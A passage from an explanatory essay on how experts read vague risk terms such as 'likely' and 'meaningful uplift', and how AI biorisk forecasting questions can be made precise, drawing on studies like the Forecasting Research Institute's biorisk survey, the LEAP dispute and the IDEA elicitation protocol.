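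Wintle and colleagues used a quicker method. They took each person's lowest, best and highest values for a word, gave the best value a score of 1, and drew straight lines down to 0 at the other two. In an invented example, expert A gives 50%, 70% and 90% for "likely", and expert B gives 60%, 90% and 100%. A's score at probability p (in percent) is (p − 50)/20 between 50% and 70%, and (90 − p)/20 between 70% and 90%. B's score is (p − 60)/30 between 60% and 90%, and (100 − p)/10 between 90% and 100%.

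| Probability | How well "likely" fits for A (invented) | How well "likely" fits for B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If both experts give an event a 65% probability, "likely" scores 0.75 for A but only about 0.17 for B, so A would call the event likely and B would probably choose a weaker word. If both do say "likely", A may mean 70% and B 90%. A would then see a 30% chance that the event doesn't happen, three times B's 10%.

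The slope of each curve shows how vague the word is for that person. A, for example, has no exact point at which "likely" stops applying. The distance between the curves shows how differently the two people use the word. An interviewer who asked each expert only for a cutoff would not learn how firmly they held to it.

Organizations can also use the curves to write better definitions, by averaging many people's curves for each word and setting the boundary between neighbouring words where the average curves cross. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that people understood definitions based on actual usage better than the official ones in both fields. Wintle and colleagues point out that averaging pulls the extreme words toward the middle, so an organization that often deals with rare events may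 still have to reserve some words for very small probabilities, whatever people usually mean by them.

### Differences between people and within one person

In the Illinois experiment, volunteers gave very different numbers for the same word, but each was fairly consistent from one sentence to the next. If people were always this consistent, an interviewer could ask each expert once what "likely" means to them and translate all their later answers into numbers.

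But people do not always keep to one meaning. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reviews some studies in which people were consistent and others in which their readings changed with the context. One influence is the base rate, or how often such events happen in general. Someone might take "likely" to mean 80% when a doctor is talking about a cold and 50% when the subject is a rare disease. Budescu and colleagues also cite Patt and Schrag (2003), who showed that people interpret probability words differently depending on how severe the event is. Training does not seem to prevent this. According to Wintle and colleagues, weather forecasters trained to link particular numbers with particular phrases still varied when the context changed.

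Translating an expert's risk words into probabilities is less reliable if the expert uses the same word differently across topics. Suppose an expert on uplift uses "likely" to mean 70% when discussing whether novices can grow cells, but 40% when discussing a mass-casualty attack (both numbers are invented). An interviewer who read the second "likely" as 70% would overstate the expert's estimate by 30 percentage points.

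Ambiguity about what the event is can also affect how people read the probability word. Budescu and colleagues found that volunteers assigned higher probabilities to "likely" in a sentence about the "most extreme" hot and cold days than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. They suspect this was because "most extreme" is ambiguous and "4 metres" is not, though they note that the events differed in other ways.

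People's opinions may also affect how they read risk words, which would make definitional and substantive disagreement harder to separate. Wintle and colleagues report that Budescu's later studies found that people's readings of the words correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. If the same happens with AI, an expert who already thinks a model is dangerous might read "significant help" more broadly than one who does not. But the evidence is mixed. The 2009 study found no consistent pattern of this kind, and Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates.

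### Do official definitions help?

The usual remedy, a table defining each word, helped only a little in these experiments. Writing the numbers beside the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", worked considerably better. The table below gives the results from Wintle and colleagues and from an experiment by Budescu's group that they summarize.

| Measure | Word alone | Definitions in a separate table | Numbers beside the word |
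|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues: average overlap with the official range | 32% | 39% | 66% |
| Wintle and colleagues: best estimates inside the official range | 59% | 64% | 82% |
| Budescu's group: best estimates inside the official range | 21% | 19% | 30% |

The separate table did so little partly because many people never looked at it. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, only 47% ever clicked the link, and those who did opened the table for an average of two questions out of eight. Even among people who opened it at least once, the overlap was only 44%, so neglect doesn't fully explain the result. A pop-up that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the word did about as badly as the table, with an overlap of 40%.

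The overlap figures depend on how researchers calculate them. Wintle and colleagues divided the width of the overlap between a person's range and the official range by the total width the two ranges cover. If someone answers 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, so the overlap is 53%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, object that this method penalizes precise answers. A person who answers 45–55% when the official range is 40–60% scores only 50%, although every value they gave is within the official range. When Mandel and Irwin recalculated the results without this penalty, agreement rose in all formats, but the effect of the format was the same.

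These percentages measure agreement with an official meaning, not spread among readers. If every reader took "very likely" to mean exactly 70%, the spread would be zero, but all of them would disagree with the IPCC. Spread matters more for a panel of experts on uplift, because it can make people with the same forecast give different answers. The evidence on spread is thinner. Wintle and colleagues report that numbers beside the word substantially reduced the variation, especially for "very unlikely" and "very likely", but they show this in a graph and don't give a standard deviation for each format.

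Budescu and colleagues found that placing numbers in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. Giving some volunteers narrower ranges than the IPCC's, only 5 or 10 points wide, reduced the spread between people by 7% on average. The narrower ranges had a bigger effect on how precisely each person read the words. For "very likely", the typical distance between a volunteer's lowest and highest values fell from 23 points to 11.

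It may be better to drop risk words and give only numbers. Mandel and Irwin gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a fictional forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance that half would survive (or die) as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), a numerical range, or both. Numbers alone worked as well as words with numbers, and both worked better than words alone. Mandel and Irwin also describe a study by Knapp and colleagues (2016) in which information for patients about a cancer treatment gave risks either as numbers or as numbers with words such as "common". With the words added, people overestimated the risks more and their estimates varied more. If this applies to uplift, asking whether a model "at least doubles the success rate" might work better than asking whether it gives "meaningful uplift (at least double)".

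Defining the words with numbers did not produce full agreement either. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, 18% of best estimates were outside the official range even when it was printed beside the word. Some people were probably careless, but others may have trusted their own sense of what the writers meant over the definition.

### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Numerical answers can also be ambiguous. In 1999 the decision researchers Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people who answer "50%" often mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea, rather than that an event is as likely as a coin landing heads. Surveys can therefore show more answers of 50% than people's actual estimates would justify. Mandel and Irwin call this the "fifty-fifty blip", and found that readers were less prone to it when they saw numbers than when they saw only words.

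Wark's survey shows another way a figure of 50% can appear in results without anyone meaning it. When people marked several neighbouring answers, he recorded the average. Kent thought "possible" covered anything from 10% to 90%, so Wark would have recorded his answer as 50%.

A few answers of 50% that mean "no idea" can badly distort a panel's average when the real probabilities are small. If nine of ten experts expect 2% of novices to succeed, and the tenth has no idea and writes 50%, the average is 6.8%, more than three times what the other nine expect. The result also looks like a substantive disagreement, although the tenth expert has not really made a forecast.

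Some methods for quantitative AI risk modelling ask experts for the lowest and highest values they find plausible. This helps to distinguish an expert who has no idea, who might give 0% and 100%, from one who expects about half of novices to succeed, who might give 40% and 60%. The numbers still depend on the expert's judgment. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reviews evidence that people's intuitive probabilities are often overconfident and can break basic rules, for example when the probabilities of all possible outcomes do not add up to 100%.

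### Do specialists vary less than lay readers?

Analysts may agree more than the public on what "likely" and "unlikely" mean, but the evidence is weak. Wark's analysts can be compared only roughly with the public in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. Among the analysts, 83% of answers for "likely" and 80% for "unlikely" were within 10 points of the most common answer. Because the analysts answered in steps of ten, those answers could stand for private estimates up to 15 points away from it. If the public's answers followed a bell curve, about 75% for "likely" and 53% for "unlikely" would be within 15 points of the average.

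That suggests somewhat better agreement among specialists, mainly on "unlikely". But the two surveys were about fifty years apart and asked different questions, and real answers do not follow a perfect bell curve. Wark also ran his survey informally and could not rule out that colleagues had compared answers.

Ho and colleagues concluded that the meanings intelligence analysts gave to risk words did not match their organizations' official ones. Lay readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment came closer to the US standard than those analysts had. Skill with numbers may matter more than profession. More numerate people in the same experiment followed the standard better, though the correlation was modest (0.25).

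Different professions can also read these words differently. Wark's policy officers tended to assign lower numbers than the analysts did, and their most common reading of "highly likely" was 80%, compared with the analysts' 90%. Intelligence analysts use these words every day and read one another's reports, so they have many chances to converge. A panel on uplift may bring together virologists, security specialists and AI researchers who have never worked together, and their expertise gives them no particular reason to agree on what "meaningful" means.

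### From "likely" to "meaningful uplift"

Wark also asked survey respondents what range of numbers they would attach to words for size, such as a "substantial" or "significant" portion of something. The most common answer for both was 20–50%, but 36% refused to put a number on "substantial" and 34% on "significant". For "considerable", 47% refused, and the most common answer among the rest was 10 to 100. By contrast, only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for all the probability expressions.

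Wark's survey doesn't show how widely readings of "significant" vary, because he reported only the most common range for each phrase. Applied to uplift, his range for "significant portion" might mean that a model helped 200 to 500 of 1,000 novices succeed, but "significant help" doesn't describe a portion, so the range may not carry over. There is even less evidence on "serious". Wark's result for "serious possibility" concerns probability, so it is little evidence of how experts read "serious harm", which concerns damage. A severity scale is one way to avoid the word, and a study of 272 experts on AI risk used one.

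None of these experiments asked AI specialists what they mean by "meaningful uplift", so they don't measure how much readings of it vary. The finding that a definition works better inside the question than in a separate document probably does apply to AI specialists, since an expert who has to look up "novice" in a developer's framework may well not bother.

Readings probably vary more for "meaningful uplift" than for "likely". Probability words all refer to the same scale, from 0 to 1, so it is at least clear what two people disagree about. Researchers could in principle draw a membership function for "meaningful" too, but they would first have to decide what the horizontal axis measures. If A thinks in ratios and B in extra successes, their curves can't be plotted on the same axis.

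Most of these experiments asked readers what someone else had meant, whereas an expert on uplift has to make a forecast and then decide whether a word such as "meaningful" fits it. This task leaves more room for opinions about what should happen next. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) discuss their guidance for the European Food Safety Authority. They prefer numbers partly because verbal descriptions of uncertainty are ambiguous and tend to imply value judgments that scientific assessors have no mandate to make. "Meaningful" implies such a judgment more plainly than "likely" does.

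## How is a vague uplift question made precise?

Putting a definition inside the question helps only if the definition is clear. *Operationalization* means replacing a vague term with conditions that an observer could check, such as replacing "novice" with "an adult with no more than two weeks of laboratory experience". It is hard to know when to stop, because almost any condition contains words that somebody could read another way.

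### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help people structure difficult choices, use the *clarity test* to judge whether a question is precise enough. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but doesn't know what the person asking has in mind. The question passes if she can answer it without first asking what a word means. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion explain the test this way in their textbook *Uncertainty* (1990). Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, writes in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about", whatever we then say about it.

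"Will it be hot in Paris tomorrow?" fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask how hot and where in Paris. It would pass if reworded as "Will the thermometer at the Montsouris weather station show more than 30°C at any time tomorrow?"

The clairvoyant knows what everyone will ever do with the model, but she could not answer "Will the model give novices meaningful uplift?" without asking which people the question is about, what help they have without the model, what they are trying to do, and how big a difference counts. More research would not help her, since she already has all the facts. Two experts with the same forecast could interpret any of these points differently and so give different answers. Once the question is precise enough that she has nothing left to ask, experts who have read it properly and still disagree must expect different things to happen.

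Uplift poses an extra problem because the same people either have the model or go without it, so even a complete list of past and future events might not contain a comparison between the two. A randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing two groups of similar people, one with the model and one without. The question can then be about two observable success rates.

### Rewriting the question

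An interviewer could rewrite the question in eight steps for an imaginary Model X, using the harmless laboratory tasks from the trial by Hong and colleagues.

1. Fix the actor. The people are adults with no degree in the life sciences and no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the laboratory methods involved. This excludes the reading on which a recent biology graduate is a novice.
2. Fix the baseline. The comparison group may use the public internet but no AI tools. An expert can no longer compare Model X with the AI models people already have, or with the tools of 2021.
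3. Fix access to the model. The other group has the same internet access and unlimited use of Model X, after four hours of training in how to use it. Without this step, an expert might imagine people who try a few prompts and give up.
4. Fix the safeguards. The developer switches off the filters that block dangerous biology requests. This excludes the reading on which the question is about the public product.
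5. Fix the task. Participants must grow human cells, assemble a given piece of DNA and produce a specified harmless virus, in a laboratory that the researchers supply. Answering questions about these procedures, or writing a plausible plan, no longer counts.
6. Fix the time. Each person has eight weeks and may make as many attempts as they like. This excludes counting first attempts only, a choice that changed the result at Los Alamos.
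7. Fix the success rule. One person, working alone, must complete all three tasks, and assessors who don't know which group the person was in apply pass marks published beforehand. An expert can't report the gain on a single task, or assume that the researchers will lower a pass mark later.
8. Fix the size of the effect. The success rate with the model must be at least double the rate without it and at least 10 percentage points higher. This excludes calling a rise from one in a million to two in a million meaningful, and it excludes treating "meaningful" as "statistically significant".

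The full question now reads:

> Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 adults to two equal groups. None has a life-science degree or more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Both groups may use the public internet, but only one may use AI. That group is trained to use Model X and has unlimited use of it, with its biology filters off, but may use no other AI tools. Each person works alone in a supplied laboratory for eight weeks, with no limit on attempts. What percentage of each group will grow human cells, assemble a given piece of DNA and produce a specified harmless virus, as judged by blinded assessors using pass marks published in advance? What is the probability that the percentage with Model X will be at least double the percentage without it and at least 10 percentage points higher?

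The original question had seven words, and the precise version has well over a hundred. It includes the number of participants because chance affects small trials more, so an expert who doesn't know the size can't say how likely the observed rates are to differ from the true ones. The two percentages come before the probability because they remain useful if someone later prefers a different effect size.

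### When to stop

The clairvoyant could still ask whether reading the AI-written summary that many search engines now put above their results counts as using an AI tool. The answer could matter a great deal, so the wording deserves another clause. The clairvoyant could also ask whether a participant is still working alone if she asks the person at the next bench where the pipettes are, but the answer probably wouldn't change anybody's forecast. An interviewer can reasonably stop once the remaining readings would all lead to roughly the same answer.

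A forecasting question can have a deadline and a stated criterion and still be too vague. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's public question *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* covers pandemics and their equivalents among animals and plants, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. The event must result from "an engineered biological entity causing widespread disease". One forecaster there thought of engineered crops that might create conditions for plant diseases to spread quickly, which would make engineering only an indirect cause. The forecaster wrote that it was "unclear" whether this would count, and started with a stricter reading that seemed to match the crowd's, while planning to ask for clarification. A forecaster with the same expectations about crops who counted indirect causes would have given a higher probability.

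A single ambiguous phrase can also make an otherwise precise estimate unclear. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the consequences if a trial found that AI helped more people with science or engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza. His abstract puts the increase at 10 percentage points, which in his model raises the share who can do this from about 1% to about 11%. His introduction describes a system that enables "10% more" of them, which could be read as a rise from 1% to 1.1%. The rest of the report makes the intended meaning clear, but a survey respondent who saw only the second phrase might misread it.

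Professional question writers also sometimes fail to make a question precise. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write forecasting questions. The system starts with "proto-questions", which are clear in general meaning but can't be resolved objectively, and adds exact criteria. Other AI agents then check the results for ambiguity and other faults. Only 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the remaining questions and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

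Bosse and colleagues also had an expert settle a random 100 of the questions, and the expert had to annul three because the necessary data were not available. They estimate their system's overall annulment rate at about 4%, compared with about 8% for questions on Metaculus, a large forecasting site. A question can therefore be clear enough for the clairvoyant to answer and still be useless for checking forecasts, because everyone else needs published data to settle it. For example, the clairvoyant knows whether an epidemic began in a laboratory, but investigators may argue about it for years, as they have over COVID-19.

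### The 2025 biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert predictions and checks them against what happens, used fairly precise questions in a study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The study surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's memo on the study, 27 of the specialists had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

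Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. In others, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. At least one concerned long-form questions about creating biological threats.

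The specialists' median estimate was 0.3% without any such condition. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team, and by similar amounts under some other conditions. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The superforecasters' results were similar.

Participants also gave estimates that assumed safeguards were in place. The specialists' median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Because safeguards were a separate part of the question, nobody had to guess whether the 1.25% already allowed for them.

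The table shows how this wording deals with the vague terms in an ordinary uplift question.

| Vague term | What the study used instead | What the published summary leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious harm" | A human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths | Whether a laboratory accident counts, and whether deaths in 2029 do |
| "Uplift" | The change in estimated risk when an AI result is assumed | Whether AI causes all of that change |
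| "Meaningful" | A number, with no yes-or-no verdict | How large an increase ought to matter |
| "Novice" | A stated share of "non-experts" who can make influenza virus, or a test score that involves no novices | How much training a non-expert may have, and how much time and equipment |

The second row is probably the most important. Suppose a specialist learns that AI matched the best virologists in early 2026. She might think this skill would help an attacker. Or she might think the skill hardly matters, but take the result as a sign that AI is advancing quickly generally and will be dangerous in other ways by 2028. She raises her estimate in both cases, but the increase measures what this capability adds only in the first. To separate the two, the interviewer could ask how the risk would change if AI had every other ability she expects but not this one.

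The date in the condition is also worded in two ways. The memo's chart shows the risk if certain results "were achieved" in the first quarter of 2026, whereas the chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a blog post on the same study, refers to an evaluation "performed" in that quarter. If a model had reached the required level in 2025, testing it again in early 2026 would satisfy the second wording, but someone reading the first strictly might say that the achievement came too early.

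Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but the researchers, working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. They could show that these forecasts were wrong because the condition was a score on a named test. With a vaguer condition, such as "AI reaches expert level in virology", the forecasters could have replied that o3 wasn't what they meant by expert level.

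The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, because some specialists may have imagined that an AI able to match the top team would also be very good at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. If they now see a model that passes the test without that ability, they could reasonably lower their estimate of the risk implied by passing. The condition would still mean the same thing, but they would consider it a worse indicator of danger than they had thought.

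The two medians are also easy to misread, because the person in the middle of the first set of answers may not be in the middle of the second. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore doesn't show that a typical specialist expected the risk to become five times as high. Suppose one specialist moves from 0.1% to 1.5%, a second stays at 0.3%, and a third moves from 2% to 2.2%. The medians are the same as in the study, but only the first specialist expects AI to make a big difference. To see whether specialists agree about uplift, a reader would need each person's change.

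The memo's 95% confidence intervals show how precisely the survey measured each median, not how much the specialists disagreed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the spread of answers in a later survey, which explicitly included accidental releases and added a $1 trillion damage criterion. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Precise wording did not bring the answers close to agreement, although wording may account for some of the remaining disagreement.

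### The LEAP dispute

A question may be precise but measure the wrong thing. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for predictions about AI.

In one question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although panelists had not given that probability.

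A commenter on the post pointed out that these are different quantities. If a panelist thinks 30% of colleagues will choose "slow", the answer is 30% whether the panelist is 51% or 99% sure of that prediction. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal found that three questions had been mixed together. The main text of the institute's report described the probability that progress would be rapid, while a footnote described the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". The survey question was about the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". Even someone who reasoned perfectly would usually give a different answer to each question.

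In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she thinks the panel has a 90% chance of saying so, and if it isn't, a 20% chance of saying so by mistake. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%, well above the 23% she gives to rapid progress itself.

Her best prediction of the share also depends on how the organizers score it. Suppose she expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Squaring the errors penalizes large misses heavily, so her best answer under that rule is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, about 35%. If the organizers use the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer is the more likely share, 20%. titotal reaches the same two answers with similar numbers and says that LEAP used squared errors.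 Few panelists are likely to have worked this out during a long survey.

Many panelists may not have noticed what they had to predict. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. The researchers had also dropped another question, about students' use of AI, because so many people misunderstood it. Neither this evidence nor the answers themselves show how many panelists misread the scenario question. If most did, and gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original claim of a 23% chance was closer to the truth than the corrected one.

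The institute accepted the correction. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". But the institute also defended the design, and titotal reports three of its arguments.

The first reason, a good one, was that a direct question can't be scored, because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. "Will progress be rapid?" fails the clarity test even with pages of description, since the world may match one part of a scenario and not another. Anyone can count how many panelists choose "rapid", so the institute's question was clear and checkable, but it was further from what most readers wanted to know.

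Second, Ezra Karger of the institute argued that a panel deserves more trust than any one member. A stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say. In reply, titotal argues that one number can't separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will always judge correctly, or may think that the panelists will choose at random.

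Third, Karger argued that the error made little difference overall because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepts this but notes that only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that people often quote single results.

The proposed fix is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, then add one or two questions about the panel that the organizers can score. An uplift survey could similarly ask experts to predict the result of a laboratory trial, which somebody might one day check, and separately to estimate the probability that the model helps someone cause serious harm. The second answer is harder to score but closer to what a developer needs to know. The interviewer needs both answers to learn that an expert expects a large effect in the trial but almost no extra harm, and can then ask why.

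The scenarios also limited what panelists could express. Panelists had to choose the best match of three, and one critic thought that even the "slow" scenario described far more progress than AI was likely to make by 2030. Someone who expected less could only predict votes for "slow". An uplift question has the same fault if its lowest option is "a small increase", because an expert who thinks the model makes novices perform worse can't say so.

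### Who chooses the definition?

Someone has to choose each number in a definition. The biorisk study's threshold of 100,000 deaths, for example, excludes an epidemic that kills 60,000. The researchers may have wanted a round number that everyone would agree was serious, without implying that smaller epidemics don't matter. But an official who treats the resulting estimate as the whole biological risk leaves smaller epidemics out of the decision, which is a value judgment even if nobody intended it.

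People sometimes argue about a definition because they care about its consequences. Suppose experts A and B have both read the rewritten question about Model X, and both expect the success rate to rise from 5% to 12%. The rate more than doubles, but the 7-point rise is smaller than the stated effect size. A still calls it meaningful uplift. A understands the definition but thinks it is a bad one, because it would let the developer release Model X without stronger safeguards.

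In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this kind of dispute, over how people should use a word, a *metalinguistic negotiation*. They argue that it can express a genuine disagreement even when the speakers mean different things by the word. On this view, it would be a mistake to tell A and B that they are only arguing about words, because they are expressing an evaluative disagreement through how they use them.

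Chalmers's subscript gambit gives each reading of "uplift" a separate label. If A and B use these labels and still argue about which reading should count as "meaningful uplift" in the developer's policy, they disagree about the policy.

Experts can answer under several definitions and leave the choice between them to whoever is accountable for the threshold, such as a regulator or the developer's board. Virologists know more than officials about whether a novice can grow cells, but they have no special authority over how many deaths justify restricting a product that also helps medical research. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance is based on a similar division of labour.

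Righetti comes close to this approach. He estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI crossed his thresholds for help with laboratory work and attack planning and nobody took further precautions. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. He compares the result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm and with the UK government's National Risk Register, which ranks risks by likelihood and impact. He says such estimates can inform major decisions, but that he doesn't make those decisions in his report.

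His results also show how much can depend on the definition. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians rose from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 8,000. At Righetti's implied value of roughly $8 million per death, the increase of 6,000 comes to about $50 billion, short of a $100 billion threshold that his own figures reach. Both sets of figures meet a threshold of thousands of additional deaths. An official choosing between these two tests would therefore have to decide whose estimate to believe only when using the financial one.

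A third official might object to both comparisons because expected deaths are an average over many possible years. In nearly all of those years no such epidemic happens, and when one does, Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths. OpenAI's definition describes how bad an outcome is, and an epidemic of that size would meet it with or without AI. On that reading, AI changes the probability of such an epidemic, and somebody still has to decide how much additional probability is too much.

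Asking experts to answer under several definitions can require too many questions. If each of the eight conditions in the rewritten question had just two versions, there would be 256 combinations, too many to ask an expert about. Asking for the two success rates helps, because anyone can then apply a doubling rule, a 10-point rule or any other effect size without going back to the experts. But changing the actor, baseline or safeguards could change the rates themselves, so somebody has to select a few versions of these to ask about, and that selection influences the result.

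Value judgments are also hard to keep out of the experts' part. Righetti leaves the decision to others but adds that crossing his thresholds would probably require some targeted precautions. His threshold for attack planning depends on whether a panel of experts judges a plan "satisfactory", which leaves room for the panelists' own standards. Complete separation may not even be desirable, because experts often know which trial results are good indicators of real danger. An official who chose a definition without asking them might pick one that is easy to measure but almost irrelevant.

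Another objection applies when the accountable party is the developer, which may gain from a definition that its model doesn't meet. If it sees the experts' answers first, it can pick whichever definition lets it release the model. Publishing the definition before collecting the forecasts would make this harder, as preregistering the main measure does in a trial. A developer may still have good reasons to change a bad definition later, as Anthropic did when the literal wording of CB-2 seemed to cover many existing models. The developer could then publish the experts' answers under both versions, so that outsiders can see whether the new wording changed the conclusion.

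## What does a clarification round change?

Even a long and careful question can be read in ways its writer didn't foresee. The organizers of an expert panel can catch some of these readings with a *clarification round*, a stage between two rounds of estimates in which experts compare how they read the question and what they assumed. Most clarification rounds also let experts share evidence and see one another's estimates. Either could bring the second-round estimates closer together, so convergence alone doesn't show that the experts had misunderstood one another.

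### From Delphi to IDEA

Most of these rounds derive from the *Delphi method*, which Knol and colleagues count among the first formal methods of expert elicitation. In a classic Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, often several times. They never have to meet, so a senior or talkative expert has less influence over the rest. But experts who see only a summary may never learn that a colleague with a very different estimate was answering a different question.

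The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps for conservation scientists, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* applies them to AI uplift.

The protocol starts with a meeting, often by telephone, at which the organizers explain the procedure and, if time allows, go through the questions so that experts can ask what the words mean. Each expert then has about two weeks to answer privately, and may read anything and consult anyone outside the panel. For a quantity, experts record two limits, a best guess, and their confidence in the limits, from 50% to 100%. The limits come first so that experts don't fix on their best guess. For the probability of a single event, the organizers leave out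 the confidence question because people find it hard to say how sure they are of a probability.

An analyst next puts everyone's limits on the same scale, usually 80% or 90% confidence. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the expert's confidence and S the common scale, the new limits are

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

If an expert's best guess is that 10% of novices will succeed, with limits of 5% and 20% and a confidence of 60%, rescaling to 80% confidence widens the limits to about 3% and 23%. Without this step, an expert who gave narrow limits with low confidence would look more certain than one who gave wide limits with high confidence.

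For the discussion, each expert receives a graph of all the estimates, labeled by codename, with the group average and any comments. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. If the answers differ because of the wording, the facilitator defines the term more clearly. Hemming and colleagues advise organizers to withhold background data until this stage, because experts tend to anchor on any figure they see, even an irrelevant one.

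Each expert then answers again, alone, and may change any of their numbers. The analyst averages the final lowest, best and highest values. Hemming and colleagues chose this average for its simplicity and acknowledge that it performed poorly in two large comparisons with more complex methods. They also recommend publishing each expert's final answer so that readers can see how much disagreement remains.

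The discussion is supposed to resolve ambiguity, test the experts' reasoning and share evidence, not produce consensus. A panel under pressure to agree could hide a substantive disagreement from decision-makers. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process makes the answers more accurate.

In one of their examples, experts estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on Rib Reef, part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16, although every expert but one had answered 0.50 or less. The remaining answer must have been at least 39, even if the panel had only four experts. After the discussion, three experts revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

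The discussion seems to have cleared up a misunderstanding. Hemming and colleagues describe the quantity as a number of starfish in one passage and as a density in another, and an expert thinking of the whole reef would give a far higher figure than one thinking of a small patch. But they don't say why the three experts changed their answers. The expert with the extreme answer may have misread the units, learned something about the reef, or felt embarrassed on seeing the graph.

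### Explaining the words and nothing else

The best evidence on the effect of explanation alone comes from household surveys. In *How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, Conrad and Schober had 22 professional interviewers telephone about 40 people and ask 12 questions from US government surveys. Half of the interviewers could only read and repeat the questions, while the rest could explain the terms in their own words. Respondents answered about fictional cases, using floor plans, receipts and short descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answers.

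One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. Some people had a floor plan that showed a toilet and a sink in the relevant room, which made the answer obvious. Others had a plan that showed only one fixture there. The official definition of a half bathroom requires two, but most people don't know that.

In the easy cases, accuracy was 98% with explanations and 97% without. In the awkward ones, it was 87% when interviewers could explain the question and 28% when they could only read it. The interviewers couldn't see the floor plans, so they could help only by explaining what the question meant. The median interview lasted 11.5 minutes with explanations and 3.4 without.

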